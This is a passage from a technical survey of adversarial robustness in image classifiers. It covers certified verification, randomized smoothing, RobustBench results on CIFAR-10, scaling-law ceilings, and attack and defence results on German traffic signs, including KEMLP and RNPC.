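A verifier can compute a range of possible values for each unit in a deep network, layer by layer. These ranges allow for the worst case of every unit separately, even if no single image could produce all those worst cases together. The ranges therefore grow too wide, and the method fails to certify many images that are safe.

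Exact verification avoids this loss. In a network whose units either pass a value on or output zero, it divides the problem into cases according to which units are active and solves each case as a linear problem. For every image, it produces either a proof of robustness or an adversarial example. But the number of possible cases doubles with every unit, and even good verifiers can handle only fairly small networks. Talluri recommends them for networks with fewer than a million parameters. The guarantee also depends on the software being correct, and Talluri cites work that found bugs in three established verifiers.

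Randomized smoothing works with networks of any size. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter established it in 2019 as a way to certify ℓ2 robustness. The program makes many copies of the image, adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, and classifies each copy. The smoothed classifier returns the most common label. If that label has a probability of at least p under the noise, and p is above one half, then no change with an ℓ2 length below

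$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function, which turns a probability into a number of standard deviations.

The formula gives the distance from the image to a flat boundary. If that distance is d, the noisy image stays on the correct side with probability Φ(d/σ). Setting this equal to p and solving for d gives σΦ⁻¹(p). The proof shows that for any other boundary shape with the same p, an attacker needs at least as large a change to flip the vote.

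Suppose σ is 0.25 and 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies of a horse image are classified as "horse". The copies are a random sample, so the true probability may differ from 0.91, but with 99.9% confidence it is at least 0.90. Φ⁻¹(0.90) is 1.28, so the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. The image counts towards certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.25, but not at the usual 0.5.

The number of copies limits the radius even if they all agree. At the same σ and confidence, 1,000 unanimous votes give a radius of 0.62, and 100,000 give 0.95. The radius of 1.74 needed to cover ℓ∞ changes up to 8/255 on a CIFAR-10 image would take about four trillion unanimous votes. A larger σ extends the radius in proportion, but the extra noise makes the pictures harder to recognise and lowers clean accuracy. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still names small radii and heavy computation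 as the main limits of the method.

### Putting the two limits together

For a fixed classifier, norm, budget and set of test images,

$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{true robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}$$

All three figures have to refer to the same classifier. A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies of an image, not to the network that classifies each copy, so it is not a lower limit for PGD results on that network. To find both upper and lower limits for the smoothed classifier, an evaluator has to attack the vote itself, using gradients averaged over the noise. The lower limit also has a small chance of being wrong because smoothing relies on sampling.

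The April 2026 leaderboard gives lower and upper limits on robust accuracy for one CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. This small five-layer network from 2020 was trained to be easy to verify. It is proven robust on 32.24% of the 10,000 test images and withstands AutoAttack on 32.64%. So 3,224 images are certainly safe, 6,736 are certainly not, and 40 are undecided. A future attack can therefore lower the network's measured robust accuracy by at most 0.4 points.

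Croce and Hein report a similar pair of limits on robust accuracy for an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. The proven lower limit is 93.32%, and the upper limit is 93.96%, the accuracy left after AutoAttack. Most of the reduction in the upper limit came from Square Attack. APGD-CE alone left 95.32%, which would have made the gap about three times as wide.

On CIFAR-10, such narrow brackets come with a large loss of accuracy. The verifiable network labels only 44.73% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 93.68% for the network at the top of the leaderboard. The top network's robust accuracy is listed as 73.71%, but no lower limit above zero has been proved for it.

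## Results on CIFAR-10

The April 2026 copy of RobustBench ranks 98 defended networks on CIFAR-10 for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and lists one ordinary network for comparison. The ordinary network's accuracy is 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

### How robust accuracy rose from 0% to 74%

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained the network that most later work builds on. They used seven PGD steps of two brightness levels each, with a budget of eight. The network's accuracy was 87.3% on clean images, 50.0% against the same seven-step attack and 45.8% against a 20-step attack. AutoAttack later lowered its accuracy under attack to 44.04%.

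They made the layers of this network ten times wider than usual because they had found that robustness needs a larger network than ordinary classification does. A robust classifier has to separate the boxes around the images, not just the images themselves, which takes a more complicated boundary. Some of their small networks gave every image the same label after PGD training, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

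The main gains since then, with robust accuracy as the lowest figure on the leaderboard for each network, are:

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES loss | WideResNet-34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Extra photographs and a larger network | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
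| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images instead | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a larger network | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first number in a WideResNet's name is its depth in layers, and the second is its width relative to a standard network. TRADES is a training loss that adds a penalty, weighted by β, when the network's outputs for an image and its attacked version differ. Every network in the table uses some form of adversarial training. About 22 of the 30 points gained since 2018 came by 2020.

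Most rows differ from the previous one in several ways, so the table does not show the separate effects of size and data. Other leaderboard entries allow closer comparisons. In 2020, one group trained a WideResNet-70-16 with and without extra photographs, and the extra photographs raised robust accuracy from 57.14% to 65.87%. In 2021, another paper used 100 million synthetic images to train networks of three sizes. Robust accuracy was 58.50% for a small 18-layer network, 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for a WideResNet-70-16.

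Recent work generates synthetic training images with diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures in small steps. Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), measured how much such images help by changing only their share of the training data. They trained a vision transformer, a network that compares every patch of the picture with every other. Its accuracy against 40 PGD steps was 56.85% when trained only on CIFAR-10's real images, 73.56% with only synthetic images, and 73.77% with nine synthetic images for every real one. Clean accuracy rose from 77.16% with only real images to 94.40% with the nine-to-one mixture. Transformers overfit small datasets easily, so the gain is probably smaller for other networks.

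RobustBench does not count synthetic images as extra data, presumably because the generators were trained on CIFAR-10 itself. It therefore lists a network trained on 300 million synthetic images in the same category as one trained on the 50,000 original images.

### Newer results

According to Bunzel, the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard is no longer complete. The April 2026 version does not include the largest transformer that Wu and colleagues trained, which has a clean accuracy of 95.76% and an accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack, 1.26 points higher than the top entry. Wu and colleagues report an improvement of 3.9 points because they compare their model with an older record of 71.07%. Much of the gain came from longer training, since the same network scored 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97% after 10,000.

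Wang reports 76.4% accuracy under attack for a modified version of the top leaderboard network, up from 74.1% for the original under the same attack. The modified network replaces the last layer with one that assigns each image to the nearest of ten reference points, and its clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%. The network calculates these points partly from the other images in the batch, so an image's label can depend on the rest of the batch. Wang also found that the new layer masks gradients, and attacked two stand-in networks to get around this. The 76.4% is therefore not comparable with a leaderboard score.

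Diffusion models can help classifiers through their internal features as well as the images they generate. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026), a classifier that also learned from these features had higher clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

### What RobustBench admits, excludes and flags

The RobustBench team wants every score to come from the same attack, so it admits only classifiers on which AutoAttack should work. In *RobustBench*, the team excludes three kinds of defence:

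- classifiers whose gradients are zero, for example because they round the input;
- classifiers that make random choices;
- classifiers that solve an optimisation problem for each image before they label it.

Each of these needs its own attack, and the team knew of no standard attack that worked reliably on all of them. The team concedes that excluding them may bias the ranking and offers to include them once such an attack exists.

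Researchers who submit a defence must have a public paper and give the team the trained network, though they need not publish the network. The team then runs AutoAttack on it. The team may provisionally list a network using the researchers' own AutoAttack result, but it marks the entry as unverified and can remove it if they never send the network.

AutoAttack also warns of possible gradient masking if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished. The warning misses some cases, such as MeanSparse, whose apparent gain disappeared under BPDA.

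The "best known" column, which holds the lowest accuracy from any attack, determines the rank. For most networks, it equals the AutoAttack score or is a few hundredths of a point lower. MixedNUTS, which combines an ordinary network with a robust one, dropped from 70.08% to 69.71% under an adaptive attack by its own designers. Equal figures in the two columns can mean that other attacks failed to lower the accuracy further or that nobody has tried any.

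### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

The top network on the leaderboard comes from a study of why CIFAR-10 remains unsolved after so much work. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. They used generators of differing quality, which they measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), a comparison of the statistics of generated and real images that is zero if these match.

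They then fitted a formula for the loss L after training. With the terms for image quality rearranged, it is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{p}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{q}$$

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the training runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as the dataset grows. The third stays the same however large both become, though better synthetic images reduce it. The formula also predicted the loss fairly well for two generators that they had left out of the fit.

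The formula gives the best split of a fixed amount of computation between network size and number of training images. With good synthetic images, the two should grow at about the same rate, so with ten times the computation, both should roughly triple. By this standard, the 2023 WideResNet-70-16, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its training data. With the same amount of training computation, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network of 79 million parameters that reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the larger one.

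Their best network, which scored the 73.71% on the leaderboard, was trained on 500 million samples drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and the CIFAR-10 photographs. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

With perfect synthetic images and unlimited N and D, only E remains, and its fitted value corresponds to a robust accuracy of about 90%. They estimate that approaching this ceiling would take 10³⁰ operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 graphics processors current in 2024, even with an unlimited supply of real CIFAR-10 images.

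The ceiling is an extrapolation across about nine orders of magnitude of computation, so a small error in the fitted exponents could change it considerably. An alternative formula fitted to the same experiments gave a remaining loss of 0.52 instead of 0.48. Both formulas describe only WideResNets trained with one method. The transformer by Wu and colleagues passed 73.71% with a sixth as many synthetic images, which suggests that the constants depend on the architecture. The estimate is stronger evidence that simply enlarging WideResNets is impractical than that no network can exceed 90%.

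### Attacked images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues examined the attacked images to try to explain the ceiling. AutoAttack had made their best network mislabel 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team and OpenAI's general-purpose AI model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and rated their confidence in each label as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals. Their average accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked versions.

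If people could correctly label all 7,371 images on which the attack failed, their average accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%, close to the ceiling from the scaling laws. GPT-4 correctly labelled 44.12% of the 2,629 images on which the attack succeeded, which would give it 85.31% overall under the same assumption.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four people labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. 1,902 images were valid and 727 were not. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had produced a recognisable object of the wrong class, and most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. The rest showed no clear object.

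An attack on this network apparently erased the visible object from about 7% of the test images, so a budget of 8/255 may be too large. The distances that Yang and colleagues measured between classes suggested otherwise, but an image can lose its visible object without coming close to any other image.

Without the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49% (7,371 out of 9,273), and the estimated human average is 96.46%. Invalid images therefore account for a little over a quarter of the network's errors. At least one labeller could still recognise the correct class in each of the other 1,902 images that the network got wrong.

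The estimate has a wide margin of error because only three people took part, all of them members of the team. Nobody checked the 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, and some of those may be unreadable too. The attack also alters a picture differently for each network, so the set of invalid images varies and evaluators cannot delete the same 727 images from every test.

A robust accuracy of 100% is the wrong target, because even a network at 95% would probably be giving the original label to some pictures that no longer show the original object. At 74% there is still a lot of room for real improvement, but a one-point lead near the top of the leaderboard could come partly from images whose labels are no longer right.

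### The cost in clean accuracy

Robust networks make more mistakes than ordinary ones on unaltered pictures, but papers about them rarely include an ordinary network for comparison. In July 2026, Bunzel calculated the difference for the 98 defended networks. Their clean accuracy is on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier, which reaches 99.50%, and 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks with the same or a similar architecture.

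| Comparison | Number of robust networks | Mean difference in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 98 | −12.01 points |
| Best ordinary classifier, ten most robust networks only | 10 | −5.85 points |
| Same or similar architecture | 96 | −7.59 points |
| Exactly the same architecture | 41 | −7.92 points |

The comparison by architecture comes closer to measuring the effect of adversarial training, because the best ordinary classifier also has a better design. For 55 of the 96 networks, Bunzel found no published accuracy for an ordinary version and used that of a similar architecture instead. Leaving out these 55 networks changes the average by only 0.3 points.

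Even the comparison by architecture probably understates how much accuracy recent networks lose in exchange for robustness. Many of them were trained on millions of synthetic images, while the accuracies for ordinary networks mostly come from the original architecture papers. Ordinary networks might also be more accurate if they were trained on the extra images.

The loss of clean accuracy in robust networks has shrunk over time. Their mean clean accuracy rose from 84.56% for those published in 2020 to 91.42% for those from 2024. The transformer by Wu and colleagues is 3.74 points below the best ordinary classifier, a smaller difference than for any of the 98. The difference in the number of errors is still large. The top leaderboard network mislabels 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, while the best ordinary classifier mislabels 50.

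Robust networks had drawbacks besides lower clean accuracy. *RobustBench* compared how confident networks were in their answers with how often they were right. The two differed by 21 points on average for the robust networks and by 4 points for an ordinary one, mostly because the robust networks were underconfident. Rescaling the outputs removed most of the difference. Networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks were also worse at recognising that a picture, such as a house number or a texture, belonged to none of the ten classes.

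### Other norms, larger budgets and corruptions

Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures resistance to only one kind of change, limited by the ℓ∞ norm. Talluri attacked ten leaderboard networks with ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets. Accuracy under the most damaging norm, typically ℓ1, was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under ℓ∞. The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes to the pixel values, so an attacker with an ℓ1 budget of 10 can switch ten values from 0 to 1 and leave the others alone.

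The size of this drop is uncertain. Talluri lists ℓ1 budgets from 1 to 10 but does not state which the average refers to, and a larger budget would produce a larger drop. The abstract also describes the 23.5 points as the difference between average and worst accuracy, but the results section gives that difference as 11.2 points. One table lists a network's robust accuracy as 71.07%, while RobustBench lists it as 63.35%. A drop is still plausible, since the MNIST network trained against ℓ∞ changes also lost nearly all its accuracy under an ℓ2 attack.

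The relative difficulty of the classes depends on the norm. *RobustBench* reports that classifiers lost a great deal of accuracy on deer under ℓ∞ attacks but not under ℓ2 attacks.

It is debatable whether tests under threat models a network was not trained for should count against a defence. The RobustBench team lists such tests among the faults of an earlier benchmark, because designers who claim robustness to ℓ∞ changes have promised nothing about ℓ1. That is fair when judging the designers' claim, but someone who wants to use the classifier also needs to know how it performs under other norms, because a real attacker can choose any norm.

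Larger ℓ∞ budgets also reduce accuracy quickly. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives AutoAttack results for a small 18-layer network and two ways of training it:

| Training method | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 46.95% | 33.30% | 22.29% | 11.48% |
| FreeAT, a cheaper method | 40.23% | 28.04% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

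At 32/255, the PGD-trained network is barely better than random guessing, which would give 10%. FreeAT's abrupt fall to zero looks as if training failed at that budget, so each column probably describes a separately trained network. If so, a network trained at 8/255 would probably do even worse at the larger budgets. The largest budget is also a doubtful test, because an attacker can use it to turn some pairs of CIFAR-10 training images with different labels into the same picture.

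The results are more favourable for corruptions such as blur, which no attacker has chosen to be the worst case. The RobustBench team measures average accuracy over many types and strengths of corruption. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, robust networks tended to do significantly better than ordinary ones, especially if they were trained against ℓ2 attacks. Adversarial training therefore has some benefit outside its own threat model, although high average accuracy on randomly corrupted images does not guarantee high accuracy under attack.

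### Tuning on one test set

All 98 networks were tested on the same 10,000 images, and researchers often know these results when they choose their next settings. Wu and colleagues, for example, compared five values of the TRADES weight β by accuracy on the test set and used the best one for their CIFAR-10 networks. The five robust accuracies ranged from 70.69% to 71.31%. The 2023 diffusion paper was more careful in one respect, because it set aside 1,024 training images to decide which version of the network to keep.

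Choosing the best of several test scores favours lucky ones. If 98 networks all had a true robust accuracy of 73.7% and their test scores varied independently, the best score would be about 1.1 points too high on average. The effect is smaller when networks are tested on the same images, because their scores vary together, but repeatedly tuning a single method could make it larger. Such luck could explain the 1.26-point gap between the transformer by Wu and colleagues and the top leaderboard network, but not the 30 points gained since 2018.

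The *RobustBench* team tested the networks on new images from CIFAR-10.1, a later test set of the same kind, and CINIC-10, which includes images from a different source. Networks with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 also tended to have higher robust accuracy on the new images, so their progress was not confined to the original test set. This correlation doesn't rule out a drop in accuracy, since it would also appear if every network lost ten points on the new images. The analysis was published in 2021, before the networks trained on tens or hundreds of millions of images generated by diffusion models, so it doesn't cover them.

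Duplicate images could also raise scores, because a network can label a test image from memory if the training set contains a near copy. Krizhevsky's group removed near-duplicates by their ℓ2 distance, but this measure can miss a copy that is shifted or cropped. A generator trained on CIFAR-10 might also reproduce such copies in its synthetic images. If 3% of the test images had copies in the training data, the copies could add at most three percentage points to a score. All the networks share the same original training set, so their ranking would probably change less than their scores. An evaluator could measure the effect without running new attacks by removing the duplicated test images and recalculating robust accuracy from the saved result for each remaining image.

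The main reason to keep a common benchmark is that earlier ways of comparing defences fell short. When the RobustBench paper appeared, there were already more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples, and readers often could not tell which defences worked. Competitions had compared defences only up to a deadline, and an earlier site that relied on volunteers to attack published defences received too few evaluations. RobustBench applies the same attack to every network and continues to accept stronger attacks on its entries.

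RobustBench has made attacks easier to compare by publishing more than 80 trained networks to test them on. Researchers used to test new attacks mainly on two well-known networks, one of them by Mądry and colleagues. On that network, the best two attacks differed by only 0.03 points, too little to show which was better in general. Evaluators can repeat the comparison on CIFAR-10.1 with the newer networks to check for overfitting, while keeping the existing benchmark.

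## Results on German traffic signs

Researchers have attacked GTSRB much less often than CIFAR-10, and each group has chosen its own networks, classes and perturbation budgets, so their scores cannot be combined into a single ranking. Several groups have used GTSRB to study questions that CIFAR-10 cannot answer, such as how dangerous a wrong label is and whether giving a classifier information about what signs look like helps it resist an attack.

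### Ordinary networks under PGD

Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, trained three standard image networks on GTSRB without any defence. They attacked half of the official test set, 6,315 images, with FGSM and with ten-step PGD, which used a step size of ε/5 and a random start. They do not name the norm, but it is almost certainly ℓ∞, since an ℓ2 change of 0.03 would be too small to reduce accuracy so much. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, their budgets (ε) of 0.03 and 0.05 are about 7.7 and 12.8 brightness levels.

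| Network | Clean | FGSM, 0.03 | FGSM, 0.05 | PGD, 0.03 | PGD, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 94.28% | 92.95% | 92.15% | 46.90% | 41.62% |
| VGG16 | 97.34% | 96.50% | 96.04% | 56.77% | 51.29% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 98.16% | 97.32% | 96.77% | 55.47% | 51.12% |

PGD lowered each network's accuracy by more than 40 points, but the remaining accuracy is surprisingly high for undefended networks. At 8/255, the ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues attacked kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM and 3.5% under PGD. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to tell apart, which may explain part of the difference. However, FGSM hardly worked on any of the three networks, and raising ε by two thirds made PGD lower accuracy by only about five more points. On ArTS, a second collection of signs, EfficientNetB0 scored slightly higher at the larger budget (92.21%) than at the smaller one (92.14%).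 The larger budget includes every change that the smaller one allows, so a strong attack would do at least as well with it. A scaling error, such as applying ε to normalised pixel values, could explain some of these results.

A longer attack on a different network also suggests that the PGD accuracies are too high. *Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* tested an ordinary network on the easier task of distinguishing only the 12 classes. After 1,000 steps of ℓ∞ PGD, the network's accuracy was 43.13% at a perturbation limit of 8/255 and 13.50% at 16/255.

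### An attack that beat PGD on signs

Croce and colleagues found in 2019 that standard attacks overestimated robustness on traffic signs. They trained three small networks on GTSRB, one with ordinary training, one with ℓ2 adversarial training at ε = 0.5 and one with ℓ∞ adversarial training at 4/255. They compared their own ℓ2 attack with PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool on the first 500 test images.

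Their attack exploits the fact that such a network consists of linear pieces. Within one piece, finding the smallest ℓ2 change that produces a wrong label is a convex problem, which a program can solve reliably. A network has far too many pieces to check them all, so the attack samples them:

1. Take a training image from another class and move it in a straight line towards the image under attack, stopping just before it takes on that image's label.
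2. Solve the convex problem in the piece that contains this point.
3. Choose a random point near the best solution so far, solve the problem in that point's piece, and keep the result if it is closer to the original image.

On GTSRB, the program repeated the last step for up to 500 pieces from each of 15 starting images. It has no step size to tune and does not use gradient ascent on the loss, so it cannot get stuck at a low local maximum.

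| Network | ℓ2 budget | PGD, 1 start | PGD, 10,000 starts | Carlini-Wagner | DeepFool | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.4 | 36.0% | 34.8% | 33.4% | 40.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary | 0.8 | 26.8% | 23.4% | 12.4% | 21.0% | 10.8% |
| ℓ2-trained | 0.4 | 48.8% | 47.2% | 49.6% | 53.8% | 46.8% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 0.5 | 46.0% | 44.6% | 46.6% | 50.0% | 44.4% |
| ℓ∞-trained | 1.25 | 16.4% | 13.0% | 11.4% | 17.2% | 7.2% |

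The new attack was the strongest in 11 of the 15 combinations of network and budget and tied with PGD in the other four. Its largest lead over PGD was on the ordinary network at a budget of 0.8. Increasing the number of PGD starts from one to 10,000 lowered the result by 3.4 points, and switching to the new attack lowered it by another 12.6. Adding a second kind of attack is therefore more useful than adding restarts.

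The attack's largest lead over the best of the other attacks was 4.2 percentage points, or 21 of the 500 images. However, it took 150 hours to run on 500 CIFAR-10 images with one graphics card, compared with 18 hours for PGD with 10,000 starts at a single budget.

### How dangerous each mistake is

Robust accuracy counts every wrong label as one error. Mistaking an 80 km/h sign for a 70 km/h sign lowers the score as much as mistaking a stop sign for a 120 km/h sign, although only the second mistake is likely to make a car drive through a junction at speed.

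Gao and colleagues gave each possible confusion between two GTSRB classes a severity level. Level 0 means no safety risk, level 1 a minor effect, and level 2 a possible serious accident. Reading 80 as 70 is level 1, and reading 80 as 120 is level 2. They assigned these levels 0, 1 and 10 points, then defined

$$\text{risk} = \frac{10\,n_2 + n_1}{N} \qquad\qquad \text{safety score} = \frac{1}{1+\text{risk}}$$

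where n₂ and n₁ are the numbers of level 2 and level 1 mistakes among N images. Under PGD at 0.03, AlexNet made 539 level 2 mistakes and 2,053 level 1 mistakes on 6,315 images. Its risk is therefore 1.18 and its safety score 45.9%.

They also combined the three networks in several ways. In a majority vote, the label with at least two votes wins, and AlexNet decides if all three networks disagree. Weighted soft voting adds up the three networks' probabilities, giving more weight to networks whose mistakes on a separate set of images carried less risk.

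| System under PGD, ε = 0.03 | Accuracy | Level 2 mistakes | Level 1 mistakes | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 46.90% | 539 | 2,053 | 45.90% |
| VGG16 | 56.77% | 195 | 1,522 | 64.52% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 55.47% | 118 | 1,497 | 70.23% |
| Majority vote | 61.74% | 338 | 1,646 | 55.68% |
| Weighted soft vote | 62.20% | 48 | 1,308 | 77.93% |

The two voting systems differ by half a percentage point in accuracy, but the majority vote made seven times as many level 2 mistakes as the other. One likely reason is that it falls back on AlexNet, the most dangerous of the three networks. VGG16 is slightly more accurate than EfficientNetB0 but less safe. It would still rank as less safe if a level 2 mistake counted for more or less than ten points, because it made more mistakes than EfficientNetB0 at both levels.

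The levels are open to argument. Gao and colleagues rate a stop sign misread as a general danger sign at level 0, but a driver or a car that sees only "danger" may not stop. The counts come from an untargeted attack. An attacker who wanted a crash could probably cause many more than 48 or 118 severe mistakes by running targeted PGD towards the level 2 labels.

The evidence that voting makes the system more robust also has a problem. In one further system, each network casts a single weighted vote. On clean images, this system had exactly the same accuracy and the same numbers of level 1 and level 2 mistakes as EfficientNetB0 alone. This is expected, because EfficientNetB0 had a weight of 0.573 in a first set of tests, which is enough to outvote the other two networks together. Under PGD at 0.03, however, the system scored 60.74% and EfficientNetB0 alone scored 55.47%, so the two were almost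 certainly tested on different attacked images.

The accuracy of the weighted soft vote also barely changed when ε rose from 0.03 to 0.05, falling from 62.20% to 62.17%. Both observations suggest that the images were not designed to fool the whole ensemble. Gao and colleagues describe no attack on the whole ensemble, but one would be easy to build because the weighted sum of probabilities is differentiable, so PGD can increase the loss of the combined system directly. Until someone runs that attack, the voting results mainly show that images made to fool one network often fail to fool another.

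### KEMLP: detectors joined by rules

*Knowledge Enhanced Machine Learning Pipeline against Diverse Adversarial Attacks* describes KEMLP, a system that adds detectors for other properties, such as a sign's shape and content, and connects each detector to the classes through weighted rules. A vote among three networks that all predict the same property adds no new information about signs. CARE and COLEP later applied KEMLP's approach to certified defences.

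KEMLP has two kinds of rule. A permissive rule goes from an attribute to a class, as in "the word STOP implies a stop sign", so the attribute is sufficient for the class. A preventative rule goes from a class to an attribute, as in "a stop sign implies an octagon", so the attribute is necessary. For a yes-or-no question such as "is this a stop sign?", KEMLP gives each answer o a probability proportional to

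$$\exp\Big(b_o + w_*\,\mathbb{1}[o = s_*] + \sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[s_i \Rightarrow o] + \sum_j w_j\,\mathbb{1}[o \Rightarrow s_j]\Big)$$

Here s∗ is the main network's prediction, and sᵢ and sⱼ are the detectors' predictions for the permissive and preventative rules. Each bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. An implication is false only if its first part is true and its second is false. The program learns the weights w and the bias b from labelled examples.

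Suppose the main network has weight 2, both rules have weight 3, and the bias is zero. An attack hides a stop sign from the main network, but the detectors still find the word STOP and an octagon. "Stop sign" satisfies both rules and gets 6 points. "No stop sign" agrees with the main network and satisfies the octagon rule, but breaks the STOP rule, so it gets 5. The probability of "stop sign" is e⁶/(e⁶ + e⁵), or 73%, so KEMLP corrects the mistake.

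If an attack instead makes the main network classify a speed limit sign as a stop sign, the detectors find neither the word nor the octagon. "Stop sign" breaks the octagon rule and gets 5 points, while "no stop sign" gets 6. The permissive rule corrected the first mistake and the preventative rule the second. Neither rule could have corrected both, because a missing word and a visible octagon are each compatible with either answer.

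The theory behind KEMLP explains why even weak detectors can help. Suppose there are n rules of each kind, and each detector gives its signal with probability t when it should and f when it should not. (For a preventative rule, the signal is that the attribute is missing.) If the two answers are equally common, and the main network is always right on clean images and always wrong on attacked ones, KEMLP's accuracy over an equal mix of the two is at least

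$$1 - e^{-2n(t-f)^2}$$

With t = 0.8, f = 0.3 and ten rules of each kind, this is 99.3%. However, the proof assumes that the detectors' errors are independent and equally frequent on clean and attacked images. Both assumptions fail when an attacker fools several detectors with one change.

The KEMLP researchers attacked a range of main networks with 1,000 steps of ℓ∞ PGD and measured accuracy with and without the rules:

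| Main network's training | Clean, alone | Clean, with KEMLP | 8/255, alone | 8/255, with KEMLP | 32/255, alone | 32/255, with KEMLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 98.28% | 43.13% | 71.76% | 3.63% | 26.13% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 93.72% | 96.79% | 71.76% | 81.58% | 13.01% | 30.61% |
| Adversarial, 32/255 | 74.74% | 91.46% | 65.61% | 83.23% | 29.04% | 41.90% |

The gains are large, but the attack used gradients from the main network only. Some of KEMLP's components are not differentiable, so its designers could not run PGD through the whole system. The images were therefore not made to fool the detectors. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained a substitute network to imitate KEMLP's answers, attacked the substitute and tested KEMLP on the resulting images. A stronger test would use BPDA to get around the non-differentiable components, which could lower KEMLP's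 accuracy considerably.

KEMLP's effect on clean accuracy does not depend on the strength of any attack. Adversarial training at 32/255 reduced the main network's clean accuracy to 74.74%, and KEMLP's rules raised it to 91.46%. Someone who uses adversarial training for robustness could recover much of the lost accuracy by adding the rules.

The researchers also set a parameter β, their prior belief about the balance between clean and attacked images, before learning the weights. They used 0.8 for the PGD results, 0.4 for stickers and 0.2 for fog and similar corruptions, but a car's computer would need one setting for all of these. With β fixed at 0.5, KEMLP still beat the networks without rules across 46 attacks and corruptions, so its advantage does not depend on retuning β.

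### RNPC: the distance between classes

Rules help most when a class has several distinguishing attributes, because an attacker then has to change more than one of them. To measure this, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, describe each sign by its colour, shape, symbol and text, and define the distance between two classes as the smallest number of attributes in which their descriptions differ.

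Their starting point is the neural probabilistic circuit (NPC), which has no main classifier. Neural networks look at the picture x and estimate the probability of each attribute value. A probabilistic circuit, a model of how attributes and classes occur together, then converts attributes into a class:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{a} P(y \mid a) \prod_{k} P(a_k \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every possible description a, such as (red, circle, slash) for a no-entry sign. If an attack changes the predicted colour, most of the probability may move to (blue, circle, slash). "No entry" is unlikely given that description, so NPC may choose a different class.

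The robust neural probabilistic circuit (RNPC) tolerates such mistakes. If d is the smallest distance between any two classes, its radius is

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{d-1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. With d = 3, the radius is 1. A description with one wrong attribute is then one step from its own class and at least two steps from every other, so RNPC can safely assign it to the nearest class. Error-correcting codes repair garbled messages in the same way. RNPC adds up the probability of all descriptions within r steps of a class and treats the total as evidence for that class.

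The full GTSRB dataset has d = 1 and therefore r = 0. Two speed limit signs, for example, have the same colour and shape and differ only in their text. Changing that one attribute turns the description of one sign into a valid description of another, so no decoding rule can detect the change.

Chen and Zhao therefore built GTSRB-Sub, a subset with d = 3 and r = 1, by merging 29 of the 43 classes into four groups. One group contains all eight speed limits, one contains 12 warning signs, one contains eight direction signs such as "turn right", and the last contains only the priority-road sign. (Their published list swaps some of the group names, so the speed limits appear under "Direction".) Mistaking a 30 limit for a 120 limit does not count as an error on this task, and the stop sign is not included, so robust accuracy on GTSRB-Sub does not cover some of the most dangerous confusions on the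 road.

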